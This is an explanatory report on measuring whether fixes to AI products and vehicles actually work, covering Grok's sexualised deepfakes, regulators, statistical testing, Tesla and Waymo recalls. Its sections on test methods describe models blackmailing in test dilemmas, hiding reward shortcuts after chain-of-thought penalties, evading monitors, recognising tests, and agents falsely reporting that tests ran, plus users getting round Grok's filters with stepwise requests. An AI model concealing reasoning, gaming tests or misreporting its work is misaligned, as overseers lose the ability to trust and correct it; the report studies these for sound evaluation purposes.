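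One would expect this pattern if the company had put a filter or an instruction on the account and left the image model unchanged. In July 2025, fixing the account could be enough because the faulty instructions were there. In January 2026, the fault was that Grok would edit a photograph of a real person in this way at all, which could happen wherever its image tools were available. A user who could no longer get a picture from the public account could still make it in the app and post it on X by hand. The fix did reduce harm, because posting by hand takes more effort and doesn't automatically place the picture under the victim's post, but it did not prevent people from making the pictures.

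Virginia and Oregon made this a central complaint when they sued several of Musk's companies on 23 November 2026. AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images* (2026) reports that Virginia argued X's January statements were "false, deceptive or misleading" because users could still create sexualised images through the standalone app and website. The state also alleged that the companies were slow to act when users openly traded prompts for getting around Grok's limits. No court has ruled on these claims.

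Virginia also used the system prompts that xAI had published as evidence of how the company had instructed Grok. They included an instruction to "assume good intent" and a statement that words such as "teenage" or "girl" do not necessarily mean that someone is under age. Publishing the prompts had not prevented the July failure.

By the time of the lawsuits, xAI had renamed itself SpaceX Super Intelligence, or SpaceXSI. In its reply, the company called sexual content involving minors "abhorrent" and said that explicit images of real people made without their consent had no place on X or in Grok. It said that it adjusts its protections as abusers change tactics, closes accounts and notifies the police. It has also filed at least three federal lawsuits against users. The company presents the remaining failures mainly as the work of people who break its safeguards. That fairly describes someone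 who uses an elaborate trick, but the Reuters reporters told Grok openly that the person pictured had not consented, and it still produced the picture most of the time.

In June 2026, WIRED found dozens of non-consensual sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician still available on Grok's website, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) and IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026). Grok may have made the images before June, but their presence shows that the company had not cleared its own website of such material five months after promising to deal with the problem. Clubic adds that guides to getting around the restrictions were circulating publicly, and that SpaceX, in its filing to go public, estimated the legal risks connected with Grok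 at more than €460 million.

### How the public account behaved afterwards

Fontana and colleagues provide the best data on the account after the January measures. Between 19 February and 27 March 2026, they used ten accounts to view Grok's most recent public replies at random times of day. They collected about two million conversations, of which 51,477 contained a picture by Grok. They then used an openly available AI model to check whether the user in each of those had explicitly asked for a sexualised picture of a real person, and whether Grok had supplied it.

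The model flagged 2,643 conversations. After human annotators checked its results, the researchers estimated that between 2.94% and 3.05% of the conversations they analysed, or about 1,500, contained a non-consensual sexualised image. Such images appeared throughout the five weeks. About 86% of these conversations targeted one person, and 81% of the targets appeared to be women. Almost a quarter of the targets were private individuals, and many of the others were celebrities or people who post for a living.

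The true share could be somewhat higher, because the researchers could not retrieve the pictures from 1,436 conversations. Users or X's moderators may have removed some of those pictures because they were abusive. If every missing picture were of this kind, the share would be a little under 6%.

This 3% is not directly comparable with the 41% from the start of January, so the two figures don't show that X removed more than nine-tenths of the problem. The New York Times counted sexualised images of women among all the images the account posted, while Fontana and colleagues counted only conversations in which the user had asked for a sexualised picture of a real person. Many of the newspaper's pictures might not have met that stricter definition. A large fall is still very likely, since Reuters noticed one too, but nobody has measured its size using the same method for both periods.

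The 3% figure also isn't the chance that Grok will comply with an abusive request, because the analysis covered only conversations in which Grok produced a picture and so left out its outright refusals. If users had made 2,000 abusive requests, 1,500 pictures would mean that the safeguard worked 25% of the time. If they had made 50,000, it would have worked 97% of the time.

The study also suggests that some requests got through because users often asked for a series of small changes to clothing, pose or setting instead of one explicit change. A filter that judges each request separately may pass every step, a weakness similar to Kumma's. Fontana and colleagues therefore recommend safeguards that consider the whole conversation.

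### Three countries block Grok and let it back

Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok around 10 January 2026, and the Philippines followed within a week. These were the strongest measures any government took, because they blocked the whole product nationwide instead of limiting one feature. All three countries had restored access by the start of February.

Malaysia, the Philippines and Indonesia lifted their blocks on Grok mainly because of the companies' assurances. Malaysia and the Philippines relied on meetings and pledges of new safeguards. Indonesia relied on a letter from X describing the steps it had taken, and made the return conditional on no further violations. All three governments promised to keep monitoring Grok, but none appears to have published a test of it or said what failure rate would lead to a new block.

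They may have tested it privately, and X may have applied stricter location-based restrictions in these countries than in Britain or the United States. But a basic test would have required little. In the Reuters experiment, nine people used their own photographs to try 98 prompts over five days. Officials in Kuala Lumpur or Manila could have done the same from local internet connections, on the app and website as well as on X, and repeated it a month later to find out whether the pledges held in their own country.

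The bans gave the companies a strong reason to negotiate, and the governments could quickly reimpose the bans. But a letter from X adds little to its public announcement as evidence that the product had improved.

### Ofcom's investigation

Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation under the UK's Online Safety Act a week later. X had answered Ofcom's first questions by then, but Ofcom refused a freedom of information request for the response.

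British law treats Grok on X differently from the standalone Grok app, much as X's own fix did. Ofcom explained on 3 February that the Act mainly covers services where users share content with one another, search services and services that publish pornography. It covers pictures that Grok posts on X because other users can see them. It generally doesn't cover pictures that someone makes alone in the standalone app unless they are pornographic, and then the main duty is to keep children away from them. Ofcom therefore said it could not investigate how the standalone service created illegal images. Three days later, creating or requesting such an intimate image became a crime in the UK, but that law applies to the person who makes the request.

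Ofcom announced its own "behavioural audit" of X and of Grok on X for February and March 2026, using accounts and devices that it controlled, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation. This would be the closest thing to an official independent retest of the relaunched feature, but Ofcom does not appear to have published the results.

On 14 October, Ofcom narrowed the case. Its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) explains that Ofcom had found pornographic material on X that some accounts could open without proving their age. X fixed this at once, and Ofcom set aside the part of the case about protecting children from such material to concentrate on illegal content. Ofcom noted that the fault had no direct connection with the reports about Grok. It has not decided whether X broke the law. If it provisionally concludes that X did, the company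 can respond before a final decision. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

Punto Informatico's *Contenuti illegali su X* reports another change disclosed that day. The company had blocked users with British internet addresses from viewing, generating or sharing pornographic content through the Grok app. This finally extended restrictions to a second surface, but only in one country, and users can get round the block with a VPN, which makes them appear to be somewhere else. The block also applies to pornography, whereas the Reuters reporters had asked for humiliating pictures without full nudity. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) says in its account of the October update that Grok was still producing sexualised pictures, but it seems to be referring to the Reuters test from the start of the year.

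Ofcom has handled another of X's problems in a way that is easier to check. In May 2026, X agreed to review reports of suspected terrorist content and illegal hate speech within 24 hours on average, and at least 85% of them within 48 hours. It must report its performance every quarter. X met both targets in the first quarter, and Ofcom said it would verify the figures with its own tests. Ofcom also said it still doubted how well X's tools removed the content, which the speed targets don't measure. There is no public target of this kind for Grok's images.

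Ofcom's chair, Sir Ian Cheshire, told Parliament's Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee on 20 October that X was an early example of a company that had changed its behaviour. To explain why such work is slow, he said Ofcom did not know what Grok had done with nudification "until we got into the investigation". Ofcom learned of the fault from public reports, after the pictures had spread.

### The European Commission and the new ban

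The European Commission opened its own investigation of X on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to identify and reduce the risks their services create. The Commission had reacted to the January measures more cautiously than most officials, saying it would "carefully assess these changes". RPC's *Online safety regulators investigate X over Grok AI chatbot images*, a law firm's commentary, explains that formal proceedings take the matter away from national regulators and allow the Commission to issue a decision against the company. The Commission had already fined X €120 million in December 2025 for breaking the law's transparency rules.

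The investigation was still open in early December 2026. Vergnolle, who has studied X's reports under the Act, argues that the company should have recognised the danger before it released the image tools. X has published three annual risk assessments of its platform, and none mentions Grok. One described child sexual abuse material as a "highly adversarial area" but still classed its spread on X as a low risk. In a legal analysis, Vergnolle identifies three variants of Grok and concludes that each is either part of X or closely enough related that X should have assessed it. If the Commission agrees, X could not meet its duties by repairing the public account alone.

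An EU ban on AI "nudification" tools began to apply on 2 December 2026. The ban is part of the AI Act, which regulates AI systems themselves, so it may cover Grok's app and website more directly than a law about platforms can. Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed another rule when it had not yet enforced the existing one. The Commission has had the Grok case for more than ten months, and the case concerns child abuse images, which are more clearly illegal than almost any other content.

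## How to test whether a failure rate has fallen

To tell whether a relaunched product fails less often, a tester has to measure its failure rate the same way before and after the fix. Nobody has published such a comparison for Grok's pictures. The arithmetic is fairly simple, but a badly designed test can make an unchanged product look repaired, and some fixes improve the test result without improving the product.

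### Defining and grading a failure

The tester should start by writing down what counts as a failure, in enough detail that two people would usually judge the same reply the same way. For the chatbot that called islanders thieves, the tester would have to decide whether a joke about locking the shed counts as an insult. If the company decides this only after reading the new replies, it can easily judge borderline cases in its own favour.

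Grading errors matter more as failures become rarer. Suppose the program that grades replies wrongly flags 0.5% of the harmless ones. If a fix cuts the true failure rate from 1% to 0.1%, the measured rate will fall only from about 1.5% to 0.6%, which makes a very good fix look mediocre. But if the program misses subtle insults, a fix that only makes insults subtler will look like a success.

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Google researchers Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 AI models on questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture, and used a language model to mark the answers. They checked this grader by having a model from another company review one answer marked wrong for each question that each model had failed. The second model flagged about 3% of these answers as possibly right. But the review left out answers marked correct, so it can't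 show how often the grader accepted a wrong answer, which would be the more dangerous error in a safety test.

### Choosing the baseline

Rerunning the prompts that caused the scandal is a worthwhile regression test, but it can exaggerate the improvement if the failures happen partly by chance.

Suppose a chatbot insults islanders 20% of the time on each of 500 prompts. The company runs each prompt once, gets about 100 insults and saves the prompts that produced them as its test. If it runs those prompts again without changing the chatbot, it will get about 20 insults, and the failure rate will seem to have fallen from 100% to 20%.

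Statisticians call this regression to the mean. The company can avoid it by running the saved prompts again on the old version as well as on the new one. Kelly and colleagues also selected for failures, keeping only questions that at least one model in a panel had got wrong. Their main results are for 18 other models, so regression to the mean did not distort them.

After a company withdraws a product, usually only that company can run the old version. Outsiders who did not test it before the withdrawal have no baseline. This is one reason the Reuters test could not show whether X's January measures had improved Grok's private chatbot.

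Testers should also give both versions the same prompts on every surface and report the results for each surface separately. Reuters' *Elon Musk’s Grok still produces sexualised images at times* describes a public account that had improved and a private chatbot that still complied. An average of the two would have depended mainly on how many prompts the reporters sent to each.

### Whether Grok improved between the two rounds

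In the first round of the Reuters test, 45 of 55 prompts (82%) produced a sexualised image. In the second, 29 of 43 (67%) did. The difference is about 14 percentage points, and a standard calculation shows how much of it could be due to chance:

1. For each round, multiply the share of prompts that produced such an image by the share that did not, then divide by the number of prompts. This gives 0.82 × 0.18 ÷ 55 = 0.0027 for the first round and 0.67 × 0.33 ÷ 43 = 0.0051 for the second.
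2. Add the two results and take the square root. This gives the standard error of the difference, about 0.088, or 8.8 points.
3. Multiply the standard error by 1.96 to get the margin for a 95% interval, about 17 points.

The interval therefore runs from about −3 to +32 percentage points. The results are compatible with a large improvement or with none, so the two rounds do not establish whether Grok got better. If the true rates were 82% and 67%, the reporters would have needed about 140 prompts in each round for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

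Even this interval is probably too narrow, because the formula treats all 98 prompts as independent. Nine reporters supplied the photographs, and prompts that share a photograph or wording may succeed or fail together.

A small test can be more informative if both rounds use the same prompts. Suppose the reporters had repeated the same 55 prompts and eight fewer had produced a sexualised image the second time, a fall of about 15 points. If ten prompts had stopped producing such images and two had started, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 4% of the time. If 20 had stopped and 12 had started, the fall would be the same, but chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 22% of the time. The tester has to record the result for each prompt, as well as the totals, to tell these situations apart.

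### Repeated runs and reworded questions

A language model can answer the same question differently each time, so one run per prompt is rarely enough. Kelly and colleagues ran each of their 544 questions six times. They arranged the questions in 136 groups of four, each with an original and three variants that changed details such as names, word order or layout but required the same skill.

They used these runs to estimate how often a model would answer each of the four questions in a group correctly four times, for 16 correct answers in total.

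| Model | Correct on a single try | All 16 answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

Much of the drop is arithmetic, since a model that was right 99% of the time on every question would give 16 correct answers in a row only 85% of the time. The measure is harsh, but it suits a product for which one bad reply can cause serious harm. On average, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six runs and half from questions it got wrong only sometimes, and a single run can't distinguish the two.

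Kelly and colleagues counted refusals as failures because all the questions were harmless. Claude Opus 5.5 refused in 1.6% of its attempts, and without those refusals its score in the last column would have been 67.4%. A test of a relaunched product also needs harmless requests to detect over-correction.

The most useful finding for judging a fix is that results on one version of a question revealed little about results on the others. In one group about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version, with 78 failures in 108 attempts. The other three versions together had 11 failures in 324 attempts. Someone who had tried only those three would have thought that nearly every model could do the task. That group was an extreme case, but for the 12 best models, most groups with any failures had failures on only one version.

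Because these are puzzles rather than requests for abuse, and nobody had patched the models to answer them, the exact rates would not apply to a chatbot that had learned to stop insulting islanders. Still, the pattern is a good reason to follow the regression test with a held-out test that includes reworded versions of the original prompts and new situations.

A held-out test also has to stay held out. Kelly and colleagues published 112 of their questions and kept the other 432 private, so that developers could not train their models on the answers. The test is not fully independent, though, because Google's researchers wrote it and ranked Google's models with it. (Two OpenAI models came first.)

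Even secret questions lose value if a company keeps using the results to decide what to change. The blogger nostalgebraist made this criticism of Anthropic's safety report on Claude 4 in *nostalgebraist's shortform*. The report described running the same tests on many snapshots of the model during training and using the results to guide the training. nostalgebraist inferred that the company would continue until enough tests passed, so the final model would be certain to pass whether or not it behaved well. An unsatisfactory snapshot can also pass by luck. If each of ten such snapshots has an independent 10% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 65%.

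### Rare failures

A low failure rate can still mean that many users see a failure. Scatter Lab reported that 99.56% of the relaunched Luda's replies were safe, which is about one unsafe reply in 227. Luda's heaviest users might get 300 replies in a day. If replies are independent, the chance that at least one of those 300 is unsafe is 1 − 0.9956³⁰⁰, or about 73%.

Unsafe replies probably cluster, as the Kumma bear's did. If they came in runs of ten, only about 12% of users would see any within 300 replies, but those users would typically see ten.

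A test with no failures doesn't prove that the failure rate is zero. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of *n* trials in a row without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate still reasonably compatible with such a result is the one that makes this chance 5%. For small rates, it is close to 3 divided by *n*, a shortcut known as the rule of three.

| Claim about the failure rate | Clean trials needed |
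|---|---|
| Below 1 in 100 | About 300 |
| Below 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 |
| Below 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 |

If one failure turns up, the limit rises to about 4.7 divided by *n*, so the last claim would need some 47,000 trials. A tester who held 40 hour-long conversations with the Kumma bear and heard nothing unsuitable could rule out only a failure rate above roughly 7% of conversations. In Kelly and colleagues' best result, several models solved at least one question in all 136 groups, but the paper still gives 97.3% as the lower limit on the success rate, using a slightly stricter formula.

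A program can run thirty thousand trials by sending short prompts to a chatbot. Choosing the prompts is harder, because the rule applies only to the kind of input in the test.

### Fixes that fit the test

A company can also get a better score by training its model on examples that resemble the test. Kutasov and colleagues did this deliberately with Claude, using the fictional dilemmas described earlier, in which the model could resort to acts such as blackmail. Transcripts that explained the ethical reasons for good conduct had cut the rate of misbehaviour on the test to about 3%, and nearly three times as much of this text cut it to about 1%. Separate audits had shown no reduction in misbehaviour, so the test alone would have given the false impression that the problem was almost solved.

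Anthropic trained a model it released, Claude Sonnet 4.5, on dilemmas of this kind, with similar results. The model almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but it still misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. According to Kutasov and colleagues, nearly every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the test, so the score no longer shows whether a fix was narrow or broad. They call training on such dilemmas risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without reducing it much in general.

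Irrelevant details can also affect test results. In a version of their test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved considerably better when the AI in the story was called Claude than when it had another name, although the ethical choice was the same. If other models react the same way, a company that gives a rented model a new name and personality, as toymakers do, can't assume that the supplier's test results still apply.

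There is good evidence that training can generalize further than this. Kutasov and colleagues matched the 1% result with about 1/28 as much text by using conversations in which Claude advised users about dilemmas. In another experiment, they trained a model on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow and stories about AIs that behave well. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, even though the stories did not focus on blackmail.

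These results are more convincing than the first ones because the training looked so different from the test that the model could not have improved just by learning to recognise a familiar kind of scene. But 19% is still a high rate of blackmail, most of the experiments used small or medium-sized models, and Anthropic designed both the training and the tests.

Kutasov and colleagues consider narrow training sensible for a narrow fault, such as weakness to one particular jailbreak. It is misleading when the reported example is a symptom of a wider problem, as Luda's remark about lesbians probably was.

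### Penalties that hide the failure

Some fixes make a failure harder to see while it becomes more common. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally penalized a model's written reasoning for shortcuts. A shortcut is a way to earn a high score without doing the task as intended, like the kernels that wrongly passed Sakana's test.

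Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During the run, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and mentioned 89 of them. If the total rose by 26%, it would take 126 at the end and mention 80, so the number of unmentioned shortcuts would rise from 11 to 46. Counting only the mentioned shortcuts would show a fall of about 10%, and counting the telltale words would show a much larger one. In a comparable run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts at about the same rate. The penalty is therefore the likely cause,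 although this was a small run and not part of any released model.

An OpenAI experiment had found the same danger in March 2025. *CoT Monitoring* describes using one language model to read another's chain of thought and catch it cheating on programming tasks, which worked well even when the monitor was the weaker model. When the researchers made the monitor's verdict part of the training reward, light pressure improved the monitored model's behaviour, but heavy pressure taught it to hide its intentions and keep cheating.

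The damage seems to depend on the amount of this pressure. OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* disclosed that the company had accidentally scored the written reasoning of several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. It found no clear loss in how well a monitor could follow their reasoning, but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research's outside assessment, *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, concluded that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the concern the incident would otherwise have caused.

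Companies have also struggled to keep this mistake from recurring. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* lists several incidents at Anthropic. After the company noticed one such error in training Claude Opus 4.6, it found another. The second error had exposed about 8% of Claude Mythos's written reasoning to the training reward, and had also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

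Testers of a relaunched product should measure what it does. If an agent has been falsely reporting that it ran its tests, they should check the computer's log to see whether the tests ran. Counting suspicious remarks in the agent's reasoning is a poor substitute, especially if the company has trained the agent not to make them.

### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises a test, as GPT-6.2 Astra sometimes seemed to, can distort a before-and-after comparison even if nobody intended it. Suppose two versions of a chatbot both misbehave 10% of the time when they don't recognise a test, and never when they do. If the old version recognises 20% of the test prompts and the new one recognises 60%, the measured failure rate will fall from 8% to 4%, but users will notice no difference.

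It is difficult to find out how often models detect that they are being tested. As nostalgebraist pointed out, Anthropic's report on Claude 4 showed that the model sometimes did. The company checked how common this was in only one of its evaluations, by counting the model's unprompted remarks that a scenario seemed unreal. Such remarks were rare, but a model could detect a test without mentioning it.

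Reading more of a model's reasoning does not always show whether the model believes it is being tested. Apollo Research evaluated an experimental model late in its training and found long passages of "metagaming", in which the model reasoned about how it might be tested or scored. Some of this reasoning was so elaborate that the researchers struggled to tell whether the model thought it was in an evaluation.

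A tester can reduce the problem by making prompts resemble ordinary requests, or avoid it by examining real use, as Fontana and colleagues did when they collected the pictures that Grok had posted for users. But users change what they ask for, particularly after a scandal, so a fall in the failure rate in real use may not mean that the product has improved. The most convincing result would be a similar fall in both kinds of test.

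### Updates after the fix

A later change can also undo or weaken a fix. In July 2025, an update to the software around Grok brought back old instructions that xAI had stopped using. Retraining a model for a new purpose might similarly weaken an earlier fix.

Kutasov and colleagues gave different versions of a small Claude model different kinds of ethical training, then put them all through further reinforcement learning. The versions that started out better behaved remained so compared with the others, which is somewhat reassuring. But the further training was also meant to make the models less harmful, so the experiment does not show whether the improvement would survive training for a different goal, such as pleasing users, which contributed to ChatGPT's flattery in April 2025.

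Researchers are trying to make such effects more predictable. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (3 December 2026), by Apollo Research with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a way to measure which pressures in reinforcement learning make a trait more or less common. A company might one day use it to learn which part of an update could undo an earlier fix. For now, the company has to rerun the test after every significant change.

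Testers should compare each new result with the original baseline and the first result after the fix, not just with the previous version. Suppose a company's test can reliably detect a rise of two percentage points, and each of six updates raises the failure rate by half a point. Comparing any one version with the next would be unlikely to reveal the rise, but after six updates the rate would be three points higher.

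## How regulators check repairs to cars, medical devices and ChatGPT in Italy

Chatbot makers can usually decide whether to measure the failure rate again after a fix. Car makers in the United States have less choice, because the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the road safety regulator, can demand the figures. American rules also require medical device makers to check that their corrections work. When Italy's privacy authority let ChatGPT return in April 2023, it looked mainly at what OpenAI told people and the rights it gave them, and much less at the chatbot's answers.

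### A US safety recall, step by step

In American car law, a "recall" is a programme for repairing a safety defect. Drivers usually keep using the car in the meantime, so most recalls are not withdrawals in the sense used here. A typical recall has four steps:

1. The manufacturer decides that its vehicles have a safety defect, sometimes under pressure from NHTSA, and files a defect report. The report describes the fault, the number of vehicles, how the company learned of the problem and what it will do about it.
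2. NHTSA acknowledges the report and publishes it. In one such letter to the robotaxi company Waymo, NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), the agency asked the company to check that the details matched its records.
3. The manufacturer notifies the owners and repairs the vehicles free of charge. Many repairs are now software updates sent over the internet.
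4. The manufacturer reports every quarter how many vehicles it has repaired.

None of these steps shows that the repair worked. According to Tesla's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026), the company had applied one remedy to 2,007,492 of 2,031,220 cars (98.8%) by the end of 2025. That is an excellent completion rate, but it would be just as high if the update had no effect.

NHTSA can therefore also open a recall query to investigate whether a remedy was adequate. It opened one into the same Tesla recall.

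### Tesla's Autopilot

Autopilot steers a Tesla within its lane and keeps its distance from the car in front, but the driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over. NHTSA spent more than two years investigating whether Tesla did enough to keep drivers attentive. Its closing summary, *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), covers 956 reported crashes. The agency set aside 489 of them, for example because another driver was at fault or there was too little data, which left 467. At least 13 crashes in which drivers had apparently misused the system were fatal. NHTSA concluded that Autopilot's controls for keeping drivers attentive were too weak, given how much confidence the system encouraged.

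Tesla filed a recall on 12 December 2023. Its five-part remedy included larger warnings, stricter monitoring of the driver at certain moments and a one-week suspension of Autopilot for drivers who repeatedly ignored the warnings. On 25 April 2024, NHTSA closed its investigation and opened the recall query. By then it knew of 20 crashes in cars that already had the remedy, according to its letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024).

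| Type of crash | Original investigation | With the remedy installed |
|---|---|---|
| Front of the car hit something in its path | 211 (45%) | 9 (45%) |
| Car lost its grip, for example on a wet road | 145 (31%) | 6 (30%) |
| Driver switched off the steering by accident | 111 (24%) | 5 (25%) |
| Total | 467 | 20 |

The proportions are almost identical, which one would expect whether the remedy had made no difference or had halved all three types of crash. Twenty crashes are too few to estimate the proportions precisely, and one can't work out the failure rate without also knowing how far the cars drove.

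NHTSA asked Tesla for the missing figures, which were the monthly mileage with and without Autopilot from January 2021 until the recall, and the weekly mileage afterwards, with separate totals for cars that had the remedy and cars that did not. The monthly figures would give the agency a baseline. The weekly figures would let it compare repaired and unrepaired cars in the same week, when both groups faced similar weather and traffic, though owners who are slow to install an update may also drive differently. NHTSA also asked for the number of driver warnings, broken down the same way, and for any estimate Tesla had made of how many crashes each part of the remedy would prevent.

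The agency had also done some testing itself. With the driver-monitoring camera covered, its researchers found no difference between the old and new software in when the warnings began. This was a preliminary test of one condition, but hardly any of the chatbots received this kind of independent retest.

Two of NHTSA's other concerns would apply equally to a chatbot. The remedy included a setting that let drivers start Autopilot with a single pull of a lever, which was meant to make it clearer when the system was on. Owners of cars already sold had to find the setting in a menu and turn it on, and NHTSA's testers could change it while driving. An optional repair helps only the people who choose it, and the drivers who pay the least attention may be the most likely to miss it.

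The other concern was that Tesla kept changing the software. It altered the sensitivity of one part of the remedy after releasing it. It also sent out updates to reduce skids and certain collisions in turning lanes, but left those updates out of the recall. NHTSA asked why in the notice that opened the query, *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024). If crashes later fell, the extra updates would make it hard to tell how much the official remedy had contributed.

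In Transport Topics' *NHTSA Seeks Information From Tesla on Autopilot Fix*, Philip Koopman, who studies the safety of automated driving at Carnegie Mellon University, said Tesla had tried "to do the least possible remedy". The letter supports his suspicion about some parts of the recall, but NHTSA wrote it to ask questions and had not reached a conclusion. More than two and a half years later, the agency does not appear to have published one. It also hasn't published crash rates per mile for the periods before and after the remedy, so outsiders still can't tell whether the recall made Autopilot safer.

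### Waymo and the school buses

In most American states, drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for such a bus and then drove around it, close to children who were getting off. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, learned of this from a media report and opened an investigation on 17 October. In *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the agency judged it very likely that there had been similar incidents, because Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week.

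Waymo traced the behaviour to a rule meant to keep its cars from holding up buses and other priority vehicles. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a software release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. A car waiting behind or beside a school bus could now classify itself as being in the way and drive on to clear the road. The remedy gave staying stopped for the bus priority over getting out of its way.

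Waymo installed the new software on all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. It did not decide to conduct a recall until 2 December, and it filed the report on 10 December. Waymo owned every car, so it had no other owners to notify. The report mentions "successful validation" of the update but gives no test results. Waymo also said it believed its cars now handled these situations better than human drivers, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

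The school district in Austin, Texas, could check this without Waymo's help because cameras on all 519 of its buses recorded any vehicle that passed illegally. The district had released footage of 19 violations by Waymo cars between 19 August and 14 November, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*.

School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses* describes the camera system, which the district installed in 2024, and gives a total of 24 violations by mid-January 2026. In a letter of 20 November, the district complained of five violations that month, after Waymo had told it about software changes, according to KSL's *Probe reports Waymo self-driving cars illegally passed school buses 19 times*. But the last of the 19 videos dates from 14 November, three days before Waymo finished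 installing the update, so the cars filmed may still have had the old software.

The later violations are better evidence that the fix did not work. In CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*, the district reported a 20th citation as of 1 December. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* lists further violations on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January.

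That makes 19 violations in about 13 weeks before the update was complete and five in about eight weeks after. The rate may have fallen, but school holidays took up part of the second period. If six of the eight weeks were school weeks, and the cars met as many buses per week as before, chance alone would produce a drop at least this large about 18% of the time. The fix therefore did not stop the violations in Austin, and these figures do not show whether it made them rarer.

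They also don't show whether Waymo drives better than people, since that would require knowing how often Waymo's cars and human drivers met a stopped bus. The district had mailed more than 6,700 citations for passing its buses since August, according to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*, so Waymo's 19 were about 0.3% of the total. A district police official said that about 98% of drivers who got one citation did not get a second. Comparing Waymo with individual drivers is a little unfair, since its whole fleet meets far more buses. But the cars share the same software, so it is reasonable to expect a lesson from one violation to reach all of them.

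### A different cause for the same failure

The violation of 12 January shows that a repair can work as designed without fixing the problem. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives the preliminary findings of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal body that investigates accidents. The Waymo car, with nobody in it, was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then prompted a human assistant in Michigan to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

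The defect report had given the cause as the car trying to avoid blocking the bus, but here the immediate cause was a person's mistake. A regression test that replayed the September incidents with the new software would not have caught this mistake unless the test included the remote assistants.

There were already signs that the reported defect was not the only one. Waymo linked 12 citations to it, the first from 25 September, but the Austin cameras alone had recorded 19 violations by mid-November, starting in August. Waymo may not have matched every citation to a cause by then. If it had, at least seven of the Austin violations had some other cause, and fixing the reported defect might not have prevented them.

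The Austin school district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children were getting on and off buses, until it could guarantee that the cars would obey the law. On 24 November, an NHTSA official emailed Waymo to ask whether it would do so (Topka 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo refused the district's request, so the cars kept driving while NHTSA collected evidence.

### The query into Waymo's remedy

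On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo said the remedy was fully in place, as Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports. NHTSA's filing mentions "a large number" of incidents, but the total is not public, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026).

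This doesn't prove that the fix failed, because most of the period counted also came after it. Suppose the agency's count covered roughly two school months before the fix and nine after it. If the incident rate had not changed, about 82% of the incidents would fall in the second period. If the fix had cut the rate by two-thirds, the share would still be 60%, and a growing fleet would push it higher. NHTSA needs the number of encounters with stopped buses in each period to tell a poor fix from a partly successful one.

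*La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports that Waymo replied that it had received no school bus citation since March 2026. If so, its cars have probably improved, since Austin's cameras led to several citations a month in autumn 2025. But a citation requires a camera or a police officer, and many districts have neither on every bus. According to Waymo's defect report, the first known incident led to no citation.

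### Medical devices

American law requires medical device manufacturers to check their own repairs, through a procedure called corrective and preventive action. A corrective action removes the cause of a fault that has occurred, and a preventive action removes the cause of one that could occur.

Since 2 February 2026, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has based its quality rules for medical devices on an international standard, ISO 13485. When a manufacturer finds a fault, it has to look for the cause, decide what to do, make the correction and check whether it worked. It must also verify that the correction does not make the device less safe or perform worse. Both requirements were much the same under the FDA's previous rule.

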